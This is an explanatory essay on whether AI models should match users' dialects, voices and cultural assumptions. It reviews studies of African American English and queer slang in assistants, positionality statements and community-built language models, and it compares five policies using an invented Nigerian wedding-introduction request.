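Even the significant effect on reliance is slight. If d = 0.12 describes the differences within each person, and those differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of African American English speakers would accept more suggestions in standard English and 45% would accept more in their own variety. The preference for standard English was stronger. When people chose between two assistants, d = 0.44 means that roughly 60% to 70% picked the one using standard English and 30% to 40% picked the other, depending on how the researchers calculated d.

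These figures cover only the 399 and 406 people who thought the assistant was using their variety. They exclude anyone who found the imitation too poor to recognise, which probably made the dialect versions look slightly better than they were.

The experiment also didn't quite test matching. The questions were in standard English and the participants never wrote to the assistant in their own variety, so it started using dialect with no cue from them. The queer slang came from asking GPT-4 to write like drag celebrities such as RuPaul, and most LGBTQ+ people don't write that way when they ask about a watch.

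In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the dialect. They took 100 ready-made conversations from areas such as healthcare, education and customer service, and had Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all now old models, rewrite the chatbot's side in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve students, who had grown up with the dialect and still often used it, rated the results.

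In writing, the standard English chatbot scored best on every quality, with the biggest leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the dialect got heavier. The models had been prompted to use the speech of a middle-aged African American woman, but raters noted that most sounded more like a young man.

Speech gave nearly the opposite result. Eight students heard the conversations with the chatbot speaking in either a standard American voice or an African American one. The African American voice reading standard English wording did best overall. It rated higher than the standard voice on qualities such as ease of communication and similarity to the listener, but was slightly less clear. Rewriting the sentences in light dialect also raised the ratings for warmth, while heavy dialect lowered most ratings.

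With only eight listeners, this result is tentative, though worth following up. If none of them had a real preference, seven or more would agree on the same voice about 7% of the time (18/256). Having each listener rate many conversations measures that person's opinion more precisely but doesn't enlarge the sample, and all eight were students at one university. Some participants were only readers or only listeners, though Finch and colleagues found similar results among those who did both.

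Each voice also came from a recording of one person, so the listeners may have liked that particular woman's voice. The user in the recordings spoke with a standard American voice, so the listeners heard a chatbot that sounded like them talking to somebody who didn't.

### Why a familiar voice can sound like mockery

One reason is that the chatbots exaggerated. People who use a dialect use more or less of it depending on the company and the subject, while these chatbots used it all the time. "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly," wrote one participant in Basoah and colleagues' study. In Finch and colleagues' heavy versions, the chatbot respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn. Comic writers have long used such respellings to make a character look uneducated, so it isn't surprising that these versions also got the worst ratings for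 offensiveness.

Better imitation would fix that, but it wouldn't answer the objection that African American English isn't the software's to use. Someone who speaks it to a stranger may be signalling a shared background, which a program doesn't have. Smith and colleagues connect this to "linguistic minstrelsy", a term scholars have used for white performers who put on Black speech. One participant disliked the idea of an AI talking this way "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

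Imitating users without being asked can also reveal a guess about who they are. An assistant that greets someone with "diva" has apparently assumed what sort of person they are, and they may wonder what else it has assumed. Some people still enjoy it. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", and positive comments about the queer slang assistant were more common than complaints that it was disrespectful (32% against 5%).

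Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ because people usually learn African American English at home as children and queer slang later in life, so imitation of African American English may feel more personal. They say African American English speakers preferred standard English mainly because the assistant's use of the dialect was unnatural or disrespectful.

The comments don't strongly support that explanation. Only 1.4% of those from African American English speakers, or about seven people, mentioned disrespect. Far more praised the standard assistant as easy to understand (16%) or formal (12%), and 9% said that the dialect assistant resonated with them. People may feel mocked without saying so in a survey, but many seem to have wanted standard English for a factual task, or to have expected it from a computer.

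That expectation may reflect standard language ideology. One participant thought the dialect assistant sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Even so, it would be odd to give people a dialect they don't want in order to free them from that ideology.

### A menu of voices

A menu lets users pick a voice and change it for different tasks without revealing anything about their race or home town, so the company doesn't have to guess which voice they want. This suits the divided results above better than any single rule, since the 30% to 40% who preferred the African American English assistant could have it without imposing it on the rest.

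Letting users choose a voice helps only if the options include one that suits them. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* opens with the experience of its lead author, who lost his speech at fifteen in Argentina and has used a speech device for over 13 years. The available Spanish voices were from Mexico or Spain, and neither sounded like anyone he knew. He recently got an Argentine-sounding voice by describing it to a voice generator, and felt represented by his device for the first time. Then the company updated its model, and the voice began to change accent, sometimes in the middle of a sentence.

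The study surveyed 53 users of speech devices in eight countries. Most found their voice adequate for getting things said, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation, and people born outside the United States felt less well represented. These voices speak for their users, so a bad match matters more than it would in an assistant, but short lists of voices and unannounced updates are problems for both.

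A menu also leaves the default in place for everyone who never opens it, and most regular users in the British survey had not changed the tone settings. Most menus let users change only the voice, not the assumptions behind the advice.

### A stated position

Social scientists sometimes include a positionality statement in a paper, a short account of who they are and how that may have affected the work. Conti and Seele (2025), in *Reflexivity and Positionality Statements*, propose something similar for AI. As Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the idea, programmers would state their assumptions and political biases to inform users of the "residual and inherited biases" that may skew a system's output.

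For an assistant like those in earlier sections, a two-sentence version might read:

> Unless you ask for something else, this assistant writes in American English and tends to assume that adults make their own decisions about marriage, work and family. An American company trained it, mostly on English text, and its advice on laws, customs and services may not fit where you live.

The statement is honest, and more specific than the usual warning that AI can make mistakes, but it may not help the person in Pune who is planning a wedding. They probably know already that the company is American. To use the second sentence, they would have to work out which parts of the answer don't fit, and those are the parts that are hard to spot. The statement would also be in the settings or the small print, far from the line about the county clerk.

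A note inside the answer, such as "I've assumed that you're in the United States and that the two of you are paying," would help them more. The user can correct that in a few words. Because the note adds a line of text each time, an assistant should include it only where the assumption changes the advice, which it wouldn't in a pancake recipe.

The general statement is more useful to people who buy, test or regulate assistants. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, companies publish what they intend their models to do, outsiders publish most of the audits of what the models do, and hardly anyone who deploys a system describes the position of the finished product. Critics could check such a description. If a company said that its assistant made no assumptions about who pays for a wedding, a researcher could ask the assistant about wedding budgets a hundred times and count the answers that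 made one.

*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that researchers should avoid positionality statements altogether. It holds that credible ones are impossible because a writer's position limits how much of it they can see. A company's view of its own position could be limited in the same way, as with the American reviewers who overlook the county clerk.

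This objection is weaker for a product than for a person, though. A company can show readers in Pune and Lagos its assistant's answers, ask what seems foreign, and publish the results, so the statement needn't rely on introspection. Conti and Seele's proposal allows for this, since it covers biases that developers find by examining the system as well as those they can think of themselves.

It is not known whether anyone would change their behaviour after reading such a statement. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, reviewed the positionality statements in papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They recommend testing whether measures meant to make researchers reflect on their position work. AI companies should test their statements too, because a statement that changes neither the assistant nor how people use it is mainly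 good publicity for the company.

### Models that communities build

The remaining policy is to have communities build their own language technology instead of trying to make one company's assistant suit everybody. If Māori speakers build the technology for Māori, they decide what counts as good Māori and who may use the recordings. The usual example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned nonprofit in New Zealand. Smith and colleagues recount that it held a competition in 2018 in which speakers recorded over 300 hours of annotated audio, which it used to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence treats the language data as *taonga*, a treasure that the community governs.

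Te Hiku shows that a community can control its data and the tools made from it. It is less informative about default voices, because software that recognises or corrects someone's pronunciation doesn't advise them about their mother's care. The same is true of much of the work of Masakhane, a network of more than a thousand people in 30 African countries that has produced machine translation results for about 40 African languages.

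GPT-NL is closer to a rival for the big assistants. TNO's *GPT‑NL* describes it as an independent Dutch language model that TNO, a research organisation, is building with the education and research network SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Ledoux-Beaugrand (2026), in *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?*, gives a cultural reason for such work: ChatGPT and its competitors handle Dutch well but don't always get its cultural context right. The project also has other motives. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), it grew out of a wish to learn how to develop generative AI within privacy and copyright law, and TNO stresses digital autonomy. A model could meet these legal and autonomy aims and still give advice from an American cultural standpoint.

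Local ownership doesn't guarantee a local voice, as the British model StableLM showed. Local builders also have to choose a standard. Smith and colleagues warn that national projects may change which language varieties are favoured but keep a hierarchy among them, as when a government supports its official language and neglects the regional ones. They recommend that such projects publish which varieties they put first, who decided this and why.

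The other big drawbacks are the expense and any loss of quality from relying on a small team. A community can avoid some of this by working with a large company. In Iceland, the language technology firm Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to train OpenAI's GPT-4, a model since replaced, in Icelandic grammar and culture. Icelanders got a better model sooner than they could have built one, but Smith and colleagues point out that OpenAI benefits from the volunteers' work and that it's unclear how much of the financial gain Icelanders will share.

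### One request under five policies

Suppose someone writes this to an assistant (the message and the replies below are invented):

> Good evening. Please, our introduction is next month and my people want to know how to share the expenses. Kindly advise.

In Nigeria, an introduction is a formal meeting of the two families before a wedding, and "my people" means the writer's relatives. An assistant that didn't know this might think the writer was asking about a product launch and offer tips on splitting its cost.

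| Policy | How the reply might go | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One standard voice | "Here is a simple way to divide the costs of the introduction between the two families." | The rest of the plan may treat the couple as the hosts |
| Matching | "Good evening, and congratulations to both families. Kindly find a suggested breakdown below." | The assistant may slide into Pidgin, or assume that a Nigerian in Houston is paying Lagos prices |
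| Menu | The standard reply, unless the user has found and chosen a Nigerian setting | The setting may not exist, or may change only the spelling |
| Stated position | The standard reply, plus "I've assumed that the bride's family is hosting. Is that right?" | A general notice in the settings wouldn't mention hosting at all |
| Nigerian-built model | "Which side is hosting, and have the families agreed on the list of gifts?" | Its builders may treat one ethnic group's customs as everyone's |

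None of the five works unless the assistant understands the message. Replying in Nigerian English is a separate skill and matters less here, since a plain American-sounding answer about the two families would help the user, while one about product launches would be useless even in perfect Nigerian English.

Matching a user may take little imitation. The matching reply only returns the user's greeting and reuses their word "kindly". The assistants in the two experiments, by contrast, produced dialect that nobody in the conversation had used. Reusing the user's own words is also safer than asking a model for "Nigerian English" in general, which can bring in Pidgin.

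The Nigerian-built model starts with the best question, but its reply doesn't require a separate model. A large company could train its assistant to ask the same thing if it had enough people who knew to ask it. The user would also have to know the Nigerian model existed and think it worth opening a second app for one question.

### Style and substance need different rules

A reply can match the user's style, their circumstances, both or neither. Matching the style alone would be the riskiest change because, as with British spelling, it would hide the clearest sign that the advice comes from elsewhere.

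Yet both experiments tested roughly that. Finch and colleagues changed only the dialect of each reply and kept its meaning the same, and the suggestions in Basoah and colleagues' study had no content to adapt. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of style. But the poor results for written dialect don't count against an assistant that keeps its standard English and correctly interprets what an introduction is, because neither study offered participants that option.

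For written style, the evidence favours a plain standard voice that follows the user in small things, such as spelling, greetings and formality. The assistant should use a dialect when asked, preferably offering a light version first. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 produced stereotyped imitations of dialects, which also supports this approach, although newer models may do better. In speech, where some accent is unavoidable, letting users choose from well-made regional voices makes more sense than matching their accent automatically, because a listener may like hearing a familiar accent but not having one assigned to them.

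An assistant should base local facts on where the user is, whichever variety of English they write. Someone in Madrid needs the emergency number 112, and someone in Lagos needs prices in naira. If the answer depends on a location the assistant doesn't know, it should ask or state its guess.

Values are the hardest to match because a person's writing style is poor evidence of what they want. The Nigerian user may be delighted that the families are in charge, or may want a polite way to keep the event small and pay for it themselves. An assistant that inferred deference to elders from the word "kindly" would be stereotyping, even if it meant to be respectful. Using a single default is no better if the assistant decides for the couple without saying so. The assistant has to rely on what the user wrote, which in this case is that the relatives want to know how to share the expenses. It can help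 with that and leave it to the user to mention any disagreement with them.
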